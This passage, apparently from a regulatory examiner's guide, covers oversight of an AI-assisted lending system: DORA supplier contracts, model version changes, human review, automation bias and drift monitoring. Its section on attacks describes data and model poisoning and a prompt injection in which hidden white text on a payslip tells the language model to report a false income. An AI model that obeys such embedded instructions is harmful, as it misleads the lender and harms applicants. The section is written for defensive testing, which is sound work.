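The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks and many other financial firms since January 2025. If the lender is a bank, it already has to meet much stricter rules on suppliers than the AI Act will impose. Under DORA, a financial firm remains fully responsible for its legal obligations when it buys in technology. It must keep a register of all its technology contracts, mark those that support "critical or important functions", and show the register to its supervisor on request. Loan decisions are presumably such a function for a lender. An examiner can compare this register with the lender's inventory of AI systems to find language models that are missing from one of them.

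DORA also requires each contract to name the countries where the supplier will process data and to provide for the return of the data if the supplier goes out of business. Contracts for critical functions also need measurable performance targets, notice of developments that could materially affect the service, and a transition period in which the customer can move elsewhere. They must give the customer and its supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier, though the parties can agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights.

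European supervisors directly oversee the suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial sector. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list of designated suppliers includes some EU subsidiaries. Direct oversight may extend to specialist AI developers, a possibility that officials raised in Paris on 2 December, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) links this possibility to banks' growing dependence on AI. Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*, provides some evidence for the wider concern about reliance on suppliers, reporting that third parties caused a third of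 the technology failures in the first annual DORA report.

### Whether small deployers get enough to work with

Davis and colleagues argue that companies that build on general-purpose models inherit problems they are poorly equipped to examine. They also argue that the AI Act doesn't settle how responsibility, information and access should pass down the supply chain. Paul and Nandy think it is workable for a company to rely on the supplier's training-data summary, backed by a written agreement.

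Davis and colleagues probably overstate the legal gap, because Articles 25(4) and 53 deal with information for companies further down the chain. But neither article guarantees the lender a figure for misread payslips, and a written agreement contains only terms the supplier accepts. A large bank may be able to negotiate, while a small lender will often have to accept standard terms. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) asks US regulators to take account of the realities of bargaining with suppliers, and to clarify how far a bank must supervise its suppliers' suppliers. In a request for information, the OCC acknowledges that consolidation among essential suppliers, including AI suppliers, can weaken competitive pressure on them.

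Paul and Nandy have the better argument on training data, since a small lender could do little with a copy of a huge training set. The lender can measure accuracy on payslips itself, with a stack of payslips and some staff time. But it can't find out by testing when the supplier will change the model, how well the supplier protects applicants' data, or whether access will continue next month, so it depends on the contract for those. A group of small lenders could share the cost of auditing the same supplier, which DORA's detailed rules allow, and the supplier might listen to the group more than to a single lender.

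### Evidence in place of an inspection

Few customers ever inspect a large supplier's premises, so examiners mostly see substitutes.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's documentation | What the supplier discloses about the model's design and limits | Whether the model reads this lender's payslips well |
| Certificate, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | That a management system met a standard within a stated scope | The accuracy of any output |
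| Independent control report | That named controls were well designed and, in some reports, that they worked over a period | Controls outside the report, which may include those of the supplier's cloud host |
| Lender's own tests | The error rate of one version on the lender's own documents | Later versions and the supplier's security |
| Audit right in the contract | That the lender or its supervisor may look | Everything, until someone uses the right |

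SOC 2 is a common control report in which an independent accountant examines a company's controls over security and related matters. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), which adds detail to DORA, forbids financial firms from relying over time only on certificates and the supplier's audit reports for critical functions. Before using such evidence, a firm must check that it is current, covers the systems and controls that matter to the firm, and includes a test of whether the key controls worked. The firm must also keep its own right to audit.

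An examiner can use a single accountant's report on the supplier's controls to test whether the lender supervises that supplier. The examiner can check when the review period ended and whether the report covers the service that receives the lender's payslips or only the supplier's public chatbot. If the accountant found that former employees had kept their access, the examiner can ask who at the lender read that finding and what they did about it. A report that nobody at the lender has opened is weak evidence of supervision, even if the supplier's controls are good.

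### An update to the language model

Suppose the language model misreads 1 percent of payslips, giving 30 applications a day the wrong income. Halfway through a 90-day period, the supplier updates the model and the rate rises to 3 percent, or 90 applications a day. The average over the whole period is 2 percent, the rate assumed in the earlier examples. An examiner who sampled across the whole period could measure that average correctly and still miss the increase. The lender's tests of its scoring model would still pass, because that model is unchanged and the tests use correct incomes.

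DORA's standard notice duty requires the supplier to report developments that could affect the agreed service levels. If those levels cover only speed and availability, the supplier may not have to report a drop in the model's accuracy. The lender needs a more specific contract term, such as 30 days' notice of any new version, with access to both versions and the right to stay on the old one during that period. An accuracy target would also help, but the parties would have to agree on how to measure it.

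The lender's software must then request a fixed version of the model. Suppliers may offer names for fixed versions and a general name that always points to the newest model. If the lender's code uses the general name, the model can change without the lender changing anything. The lender should also store the version's identifier with every income figure, so that an examiner can compare the identifiers in the log with the list of approved versions.

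Before approving the new version, the lender tests it on 1,000 past payslips for which two people have checked the correct income. The old version should misread about 10 and the new one about 30. If the lender allows up to 17 errors, a version with a true error rate of 1 percent will fail less than 2 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 3 percent will pass less than 1 percent of the time. A sample of 59 payslips would be too small, because the old version would have a 45 percent chance of at least one error and the new version an 83 percent chance. The test set should match the mix of languages and photo quality in current applications, and the lender should not let the supplier train on it.

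With the notice and the test, the lender would have found the problem before the new version read any applicant's payslip. With notice alone, it would have known that the model was changing, but not that it was getting worse. The version record cannot prevent the errors, but it makes them easier to repair. If the lender discovers the problem on the last day, the new version has read 135,000 payslips and misread about 4,050 of them. The lender can use the record to identify and recheck those 135,000, instead of rechecking all 270,000 from the period.

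The lender can cause the same problem itself. Paul and Nandy point out that rewording the instructions to a language model can change its behaviour without clearly counting as a substantial modification under the Act. They propose repeating automated tests within four hours of some changes and adding a manual review within 48 hours for others. The lender should run the 1,000-payslip test after any edit to the instruction that tells the model which figure to return.

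### Losing access: the Belo case

In April 2026, Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, from its AI model, Claude. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* reproduces the e-mail, in which Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected many signs of usage policy violations and that its team had reviewed them. The e-mail did not identify the violation, and Belo could appeal only through an online form. More than 60 employees lost a work tool, its connections to other software and their conversation histories. Access returned after 15 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Pato Molina, the Belo executive who had complained publicly, wrote that the case had apparently been a false positive.

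Most of these details come from Molina's own posts. Both news reports describe the lost accounts as staff accounts, although Davis and colleagues call them "downstream", which might suggest they belonged to Belo's customers. The case is therefore evidence that a supplier can suddenly stop a company's internal work, and that human review by the supplier does not always prevent a mistake. It is weaker evidence about services to customers.

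For the lender, a cut-off of the same length would stop income readings for about 1,875 applications, if they arrive evenly around the clock. If its contingency plan is for staff to type in the incomes, an examiner can use simple arithmetic to show that the plan falls short. At two minutes per payslip, the six reviewers could enter 1,440 in an eight-hour day, less than half of the 3,000 that arrive each day, and they would have no time to review refusals.

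DORA requires an exit strategy for technology that supports a critical function. Under the Commission's regulation, the plan must be realistic, allow for unexpected termination and persistent outages, and be tested periodically. Hodge (2026) reports in *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms* that the regulator also issued guidelines for large banks in October 2026 on outages and the loss of critical suppliers. To test the lender's plan, the examiner could have staff disconnect the language model in a copy of the system and track the next 100 applications. The applications should wait in a queue or go to a backup, and none should reach the scoring model with an income of zero.

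Molina advised against depending on one supplier. A second supplier brings extra costs, but it is a useful backup only if its model has passed the same payslip test and runs on a different cloud host. DORA requires minimum notice periods for termination, but a supplier might call an immediate cut-off a "suspension", so the lender should make sure the contract's notice term covers both. It should also check that the supplier's usage policy permits credit decisions, because otherwise it could lose access even if the supplier makes no mistake.

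### Protection against attack

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's defences must cover attacks specific to AI, several of which could affect the lender:

- **Data poisoning:** a group of fraudsters takes out small loans and repays them, so that the next version of the scoring model gives people like them better scores.
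- **Model poisoning:** the lender downloads a ready-made model component that someone has tampered with.
- **Evasion:** an applicant adds tiny white text to a payslip, telling the language model to report an income of 6,000 euros.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** someone sends the scoring service thousands of invented applications to work out how the model scores people.

The examiner can test for evasion by uploading payslips that show an income of 2,000 euros and contain a hidden instruction to return 6,000. Restricting the language model's output to an income figure does not stop this attack, because 6,000 is a valid figure. Comparing the result with salary payments on the applicant's bank statement might stop it.

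The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, while the lender has to protect the secret key that identifies its software to the supplier. Anyone who copies the key can send requests in the lender's name, run up its bill, and perhaps set off the kind of policy alarm that led to Belo losing access. An examiner would ask who can read the key and when the lender last replaced it, then check that the old key no longer works.

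Some companies will be able to reuse security work done for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. According to A&O Shearman, a high-risk system that falls under that act and meets certain of its conditions will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. The Cyber Resilience Act concerns products placed on the market, so a lender that built a system for its own use probably can't benefit.

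DORA requires most financial firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. Supervisors also select some firms for a more demanding exercise, normally every three years, in which testers attack live systems as a real intruder would. Suppliers may have to take part, and several customers of the same supplier can share one test. An examiner should read the scope of these tests before relying on them, because testers who concentrate on networks and passwords may not try to deceive the AI system with false documents, such as a doctored payslip.

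## Human review and the power to intervene

Human oversight means arrangements that let people understand, question, override or stop an AI system in use. An examiner first establishes which decisions those arrangements cover. At the lender, the six reviewers see only the 1,200 applications a day that the software recommends refusing, so they would not see an application approved on the basis of a doctored payslip.

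### Four arrangements

A reviewer at the lender must confirm each refusal before the letter goes out. Paul and Nandy reserve this arrangement, approval before action, for irreversible actions.

The lender could use selective review for its 1,800 daily approvals, with staff reading some of them afterwards, chosen at random or because something looks odd, such as an income far above last year's. If the language model misreads 2 percent of these payslips too, 36 approvals a day will use a wrong income, and some of those borrowers may get loans they can't afford. Paul and Nandy would make the sample large enough to detect a stated error rate with a stated confidence.

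A supervisor can also watch the system as a whole and stop it when something goes wrong, without deciding individual cases. This supervisor is called a "human on the loop", while someone who approves each action is a "human in the loop". The system's speed limits which of these roles is practical. In Paul and Nandy's example, an agent retrieves documents, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds, so nobody can intervene unless the software pauses.

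Finally, an applicant can appeal to a person. Appeals reveal only the errors that applicants notice and pursue. If a refusal letter leaves out the income figure, the applicant can't tell from it that a payslip was misread. Many people also don't know they can ask for a human review. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention. A low number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that the refusals were right.

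### Articles 14 and 26(2)

Article 14 of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, is mainly a rule about design. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

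- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Awareness of automation bias is much easier to demonstrate than resistance to it. A lender could point to one slide in a training course.

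Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Such a rule would have barred a lone Rite Aid employee from acting on an alert. Two people who each catch 55 percent of false matches would together catch about 80 percent if they judge independently, but only 55 percent if the second simply agrees with the first.

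Article 26(2) requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so there is no legal maximum number of cases per reviewer. Once both articles apply to the lender in December 2027, an examiner can compare the oversight measures in its fundamental-rights impact assessment with what its reviewers do in practice.

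Buscemi and colleagues class all seven of their checks on human oversight as controls rather than tests, so none measures how well people perform. A lender could pass all seven even if its reviewers missed half the errors.

### When human involvement counts under data-protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to the lender. It generally forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express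 a view and contest the decision.

The lender can avoid these conditions for its refusals only if its six reviewers really make the decisions. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Guidance that European regulators endorsed in 2018 requires the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

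The Dutch regulator has gone into more detail. According to PPC Land, its March 2025 draft requires reviewers to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when warranted. The final guidance came out that July and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, calls on reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. A reviewer who can see only the score and the data behind it would struggle to do this, but being able to phone the applicant, for example to ask about a new job, would help.

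In August 2026 the same regulator fined Uber 824.99 million euros. It found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts because of suspected fraud or low customer ratings, which cut off their income from the platform. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, attributes the finding to a complete absence of human intervention. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations, according to a news report on Euronext. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* confirmed in October that no court had given a final ruling. Because the regulator found no human involvement at all, the case doesn't settle how much is enough. It's less certain that a regulator would find against a lender whose reviewers confirm each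 refusal in five seconds, but the lender would still be at risk.

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Whether a person was really involved still matters, because the safeguards apply only to significant decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* interprets meaningful involvement as requiring someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has authority to change it. The ICO talked to more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on recruitment tools without effective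 human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

The EU may loosen its rule as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that the new text would let an organisation fully automate a decision even where a human could have made it.

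The AI Act and the GDPR can treat the same system differently. If the lender replaced its reviewers with a supervisor who has a stop button, the system might still satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, but every refusal would be a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### What reviewers need

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on computer science, psychology and law to propose a framework for effective oversight, which it divides into monitoring and intervening. To monitor a system, people must have relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the skill, authority and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. An examiner could check whether the lender's reviewers meet these conditions.

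| Condition | Evidence at the lender | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Screen designs; a list of the records reviewers can open | Ask a reviewer to find the payslip, the income figure and the cut-off for a current case |
| Competence | Training records with test results | Give reviewers unusual payslips for which the examiner knows the correct income |
| Time | Rosters, case counts and time stamps | Time the full task and compare it with the minutes available |
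| Authority | A written power to overturn proposals | Trace a sample of overrides to the letters that applicants received |
| Freedom from pressure to agree | Targets, bonus rules and appraisals | Interview reviewers without their manager; compare the appraisals of those who override often and rarely |

Pressure to agree with an AI system's outputs rarely appears in a written policy. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. The design of the review software can also encourage acceptance. Suppose a reviewer can confirm a refusal with one click, but an override requires a written justification and a manager's signature, and takes 12 minutes. Each override would then take as long as almost six average cases. Requiring a short reason for both decisions would reduce this imbalance.

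Gaube and colleagues note that explanations and transparency don't guarantee that people understand a system or intervene reliably. Adding another overseer doesn't guarantee this either. When they applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

### Time per case

Six reviewers who each work seven hours have 2,520 minutes in total, or 2.1 minutes for each of 1,200 cases, before subtracting time for breaks or phone calls.

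The examiner compares this with the time the task takes. Suppose a careful reviewer needs 3.5 minutes to open the payslip, compare the income figure, read the payment history and write a reason. The day's cases would take 70 hours, a full day's work for ten reviewers. The six reviewers could handle 720 cases properly and would have no time for the other 480. One of Paul and Nandy's automated checks compares reviewers' capacity with the length of the queue, so a lender can watch for this problem without waiting for an examiner.

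Average times can be misleading. A reviewer might confirm 120 cases in 15 seconds each and spend almost five minutes on each of the other 80, which also averages 2.1 minutes. That could be sensible if the 120 applications were hopeless, but an application would also look hopeless if the language model had turned a monthly income of 2,450 euros into 245, and the reviewer would need to open the payslip to discover the error.

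The examiner should also sit beside several reviewers and note which records they open and in what order. People tend to work more carefully when someone is watching, so the examiner compares these sessions with timestamps from ordinary days. If a reviewer takes four minutes per case under observation but only 40 seconds the following week, the observed sessions are a poor guide to normal practice.

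### Experiments on automation bias

Even reviewers with enough time may follow a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from about 82 percent to about 46 percent.

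Training in AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases and gave them recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group's average accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others. The trial was small and the physicians had no real patients to question, but it is still a reason not to accept a training certificate as proof that a reviewer will catch errors.

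Reviewers can also adopt a system's bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Participants with no AI advice, or unbiased advice, chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases. The lender therefore can't assume its reviewers will correct the gap in approvals between ethnic groups. An examiner should compare override rates between groups.

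Many of these experiments use simulated decisions, in which a mistake harms nobody. A study of real decisions gives more reason for optimism. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) examined an American child-welfare office where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff who screened calls were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had information from the call as well as the score.

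In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The lender's reviewers can probably read a blurred payslip better than the language model, but they may be worse than the scoring model at predicting default. If so, these findings suggest that reviewers would do more good by checking the facts behind a score than by questioning the score.

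### Override rates

Suppose the reviewers overturn 2 percent of proposed refusals, or 24 a day. The software might have made 24 mistakes, all of which the reviewers caught. It might also have made 240 and the reviewers caught a tenth of them. In the worst case, the reviewers overturned 24 sound refusals and missed every real error. The override rate is

*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

where *e* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers overturn, and *f* is the share of correct proposals that they overturn. Many combinations of the three give 2 percent, so the rate alone cannot show whether the review works.

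Differences between reviewers are more informative. Each reviewer handles about 4,000 cases over 20 working days and would overturn 80 at the average rate. If the software assigns cases at random and one reviewer overturned 12 while another overturned 160, chance would not explain the difference. The first reviewer may be confirming refusals without reading them, while the second may be lenient or may be the only one who opens the payslips. To find out, the examiner has experienced staff decide a sample of both reviewers' cases again, without seeing the software's proposals or the original decisions.

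A high override rate does not prove that human review is good. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm and 10 percent performed better. An examiner who praised a lender for frequent overrides could encourage bad ones.

### Inserting known errors

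The examiner can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by putting cases with known errors into their queue. Airport security managers similarly project images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens.

At the lender, the examiner copies old applications, removes the applicants' names and adds errors. In some copies the recorded income no longer matches the payslip, and in others the payment history belongs to someone else. A reviewer should be able to find the errors from the records on the screen. The lender tells reviewers that such tests take place but not when, and blocks the software from sending letters about the test cases.

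Suppose the reviewers catch 22 of 40 inserted errors, or 55 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 40 to 70 percent. If all 24 daily overrides are correct and real errors are about as hard to spot as the inserted ones, the software makes about 44 wrong proposals a day and the reviewers miss 20 of them. The interval implies between about 10 and 36 missed errors a day. Even at 10 a day, thousands of people a year are wrongly refused after human review.

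The examiner would need roughly 95 inserted errors to narrow the margin to about 10 percentage points either way. Ranking the reviewers would take many more, because with 40 errors each reviewer sees only six or seven, and someone who catches two of seven may be no worse than someone who catches five.

The examiner should also insert sound refusals. A reviewer who overturned half of all proposals at random would catch about half of the errors. Without sound refusals in the test, the examiner could not see that this reviewer was unable to tell sound refusals from mistaken ones.

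The spacing of planted errors also matters, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for tools missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. An examiner who plants 40 errors in a special batch of 80 cases will probably overestimate how many errors reviewers catch in their normal work. Planting the same 40 at two a day for 20 days would keep them about as rare as real errors.

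### Testing the stop function

The examiner tests the stop function in a copy of the system with perhaps 50 invented applications in progress. Someone who would have to stop the real system should press the button, without help from an engineer. The examiner then checks that both models stop receiving requests, no letters go out, and the waiting applications aren't refused. After a restart, the system should process each one exactly once. For the lender, a safe state could be a queue that staff can work through by hand.

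The authority to stop the system matters as much as the mechanism for stopping it. If applications arrive evenly around the clock, the lender receives 125 an hour. If staff took 40 minutes to find the only manager allowed to stop the system, it would process about 83 more applications in that time. The reviewers work seven hours a day but the software runs continuously, so the examiner should ask who can stop it at three in the morning, then call that person's number.

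Staff also need to know when to use the button, because stopping the system costs money and someone may later blame them for a false alarm. A written rule helps, such as stopping the system if the language model returns no income figure for 5 percent of payslips within an hour. The examiner can pick a day when the model crossed that threshold and ask what staff did.

### Green's objection and the replies

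In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that these policies can make matters worse. He reviewed 41 of them and found little evidence that people can perform the oversight the policies expect. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer criticism of a system by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Front-line staff then take the blame instead of the officials who chose the system and the company that sold it.

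Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification and approve or reject it.

Gaube and colleagues accept much of the diagnosis. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. But they think organisations can often reduce this problem through better design. They consider oversight effective if it makes harms fewer and less severe, and they divide the work into layers. A reviewer corrects single outputs, a developer looks for patterns across many cases and retrains the model, and a compliance officer enforces legal duties. At the lender, a reviewer who sees three misread Polish payslips in a morning would fix those cases and report the pattern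 to someone who can change the software.

They have not yet shown that their framework reduces harm. They applied its template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it clarified responsibilities and exposed risks, but they did not measure errors before and after using it. They also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems in which several AI agents interact.

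The AI Act only partly addresses Green's worry about false reassurance. Under Article 14, oversight is aimed particularly at risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements, so having a reviewer does not excuse bad data or an inaccurate model. But the lender assesses its own credit-scoring system and does not have to show anyone else beforehand that its reviewers catch errors.

The experiments support Green's doubts about unaided human judgement, but the child-welfare study suggests that people with independent information can catch some bad scores. Examiners will find Green's demand for evidence the most useful part of his argument. If a lender assumes in its risk assessment that reviewers catch every wrongful refusal, and the measured catch rate is 55 percent, the lender has to revise the assessment or improve the system.

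The lender could halve the 20 wrongful refusals that get through each day by raising the catch rate from 55 to about 77 percent, or by halving the number of wrong proposals. If it reduced wrong proposals by reading payslips more accurately, it would also prevent some of the mistaken approvals that no reviewer sees.

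## Monitoring performance and drift after release

Someone has to measure an AI system regularly and compare the results with an earlier standard to notice that its performance has declined. A reviewer who corrects one misread payslip can't tell that the language model now misreads twice as many as it did in the spring. Regular measurement is mainly meant to detect drift, a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes, that can make a system less accurate.

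### The baseline

Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires a provider to test a high-risk system before release, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand and suited to the intended purpose. A probabilistic threshold limits how often something may go wrong. The lender might allow the language model to misread at most 2 percent of payslips and require the scoring model to reach an AUC of at least 0.75. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing would score 0.5. As with tolerances for bias, an examiner checks that the thresholds are dated before the first test run.

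The accuracy figures a provider declares still matter after release. Article 15, in Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its life. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a system as malfunctioning if it falls below the performance stated in its technical documentation. This gives a provider some reason to declare a low figure, since the system can then get much worse before it counts as malfunctioning. An examiner should compare the declared accuracy with the actual test results.

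The lender also needs a baseline for its applicants. Scores from all applicants in a recent period before release would be better than the training data, which include only people who received a loan and so contain fewer low scores. Comparing new applicants with the training data would raise an alarm on the first day.

### From a measurement to a decision

Monitoring is a repeated cycle in which staff measure, compare, raise an alert, investigate, act and record what they did. Suppose the lender sorts applications into four bands by score. The lowest band held 20 percent of applications before release, but one Monday in October it holds 30 percent. With 3,000 applications a day, chance would rarely move that share by more than about 1.5 percentage points, so the software alerts the manager.

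An analyst reruns 500 applications from August and gets the same scores as before, which makes a fault in the scoring software unlikely. She then finds that 750 applicants a day now arrive through a price-comparison website and 450 of them fall in the lowest band. The other applicants look much as they did in August.

Deciding what to do is harder. The model may be right about the newcomers, but the lender has no repayment records for people who came through that website. Meanwhile, if the cut-off lies two thirds of the way up the second band, the software now proposes 1,500 refusals a day instead of 1,200, so the six reviewers have 1.7 minutes for each case instead of 2.1. The manager might add two reviewers, leave the cut-off alone, and set a date to check how the newcomers are repaying. The record should include the alert, the analyst's evidence, the decision, the reason and that date.

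### What can change

| What changed | Example at the lender | First sign | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A comparison website brings in lower-paid applicants | The shares of applicants in the score bands move | Check accuracy for the newcomers; retrain if it is poor |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes | Interest rates rise, and people with the same incomes and debts default more often | Late payments, months afterwards | Recalibrate or retrain the scoring model |
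| The software | The upload page starts to compress photographs, or the supplier updates the language model | A sudden jump on the day of the change | Undo the change and recheck the affected applications |

Engineers often call a change in the inputs "data drift" and a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes "concept drift". The right fix depends on which has occurred. If compressed photographs cause incomes to be misread, retraining the scoring model would be a bad response, because the new model would learn from the wrong incomes.

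The hardest drift to detect is a change in the relation between borrowers' data and their likelihood of default. If interest rates rise but nobody's income, debts or payment history changes, every score stays the same. Suppose the model predicts that 5 percent of the 2,000 borrowers in one score band, or 100 people, will default, and 140 do. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, yet the application data would show no change.

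### The population stability index

Lenders commonly summarise a shift in scores with the population stability index (PSI). For each score band, it takes the difference between the actual and expected share of applicants and multiplies it by the natural logarithm of their ratio. The index is the sum over all bands:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

A band that grows gives two positive factors and a band that shrinks gives two negative ones, so changes in different bands cannot cancel out. For the lender's October figures, the calculation is:

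| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | Logarithm of the ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Second | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 30% | 25% | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.009 |
| Highest | 20% | 15% | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.014 |
| Total | | | | | 0.064 |

Many lenders would not act on an index of 0.064, because the customary alert level is 0.1. But the lowest band has grown by half, and the reviewers have 300 more cases a day. The index also doesn't show the direction of the shift. It would also be 0.064 if the highest band had grown to 30 percent and the lowest had shrunk to 15, with the second at 25 and the third at 30.

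The customary levels are a rule of thumb from credit scoring, which textbooks such as Naeem Siddiqi's *Credit Risk Scorecards* (2006) passed on. Practitioners assume no significant change below 0.1, investigate between 0.1 and 0.25, and treat the population as substantially different above 0.25. These levels do not come from a statistical test or an estimate of the harm a shift would cause. Companies also use different ones. Bizzi, a software vendor, describes its own rules in *Continuous monitoring and evaluation*, where 0.1 is a warning and 0.25 triggers retraining. RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website, puts the trigger for revalidating a model at 0.20 and calls this standard practice.

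A fixed level also doesn't account for sample size. Bilal Yurdakul showed in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018) that when nothing has changed, the index approximately follows a chi-square distribution scaled by the sample sizes. At a branch with 100 applicants and ten bands, chance alone would push it above 0.1 about a third of the time. With 3,000 applicants and four bands, it would exceed 0.003 by chance on fewer than one day in twenty. The lender's 0.064 is therefore almost certainly a real change, but the index doesn't show whether the change matters.

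Several other measures are useful alongside it. One is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 10 percentage points in the lender's case. Staff can also track each input separately, including how often it is missing, since a score can stay the same while two inputs move in opposite directions. They should also calculate the main measures by group. RiskTemplate gives the example of a bank that tracked only overall accuracy and so failed to notice that its credit model had become less fair as its applicants changed.

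### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The lender counts a loan as a default if a payment is 90 days late within the first two years. If a borrower misses the first monthly payment, the loan would count as a default after about four months, but the lender can't rule out a default on a loan made in December 2026 until December 2028 or later. By then, the lender may have retrained the scoring model several times.

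In the meantime, staff can look at earlier signs, such as the share of loans with a payment 30 days late after six months. They need to compare loans of the same age. If 1.2 percent of January's loans were 30 days late after six months, compared with 1.8 percent of April's, the later loans are doing worse. Comparing all current loans with last year's would be misleading for a fast-growing lender, because many of its loans would be too new to have fallen behind. Early signs are imperfect because some people pay a month late and then catch up.

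The outcomes of refused applicants never arrive, so ordinary monitoring catches mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals.

This gap can make the model look better than it is. Suppose the lender raises its cut-off and refuses 50 percent of applicants instead of 40. Defaults among its borrowers will probably fall, even though the model is no better at predicting who will repay and the lender may be turning away more people who would have repaid. An examiner should read the default rate together with the refusal rate and the history of the cut-off.

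### Language models and agents

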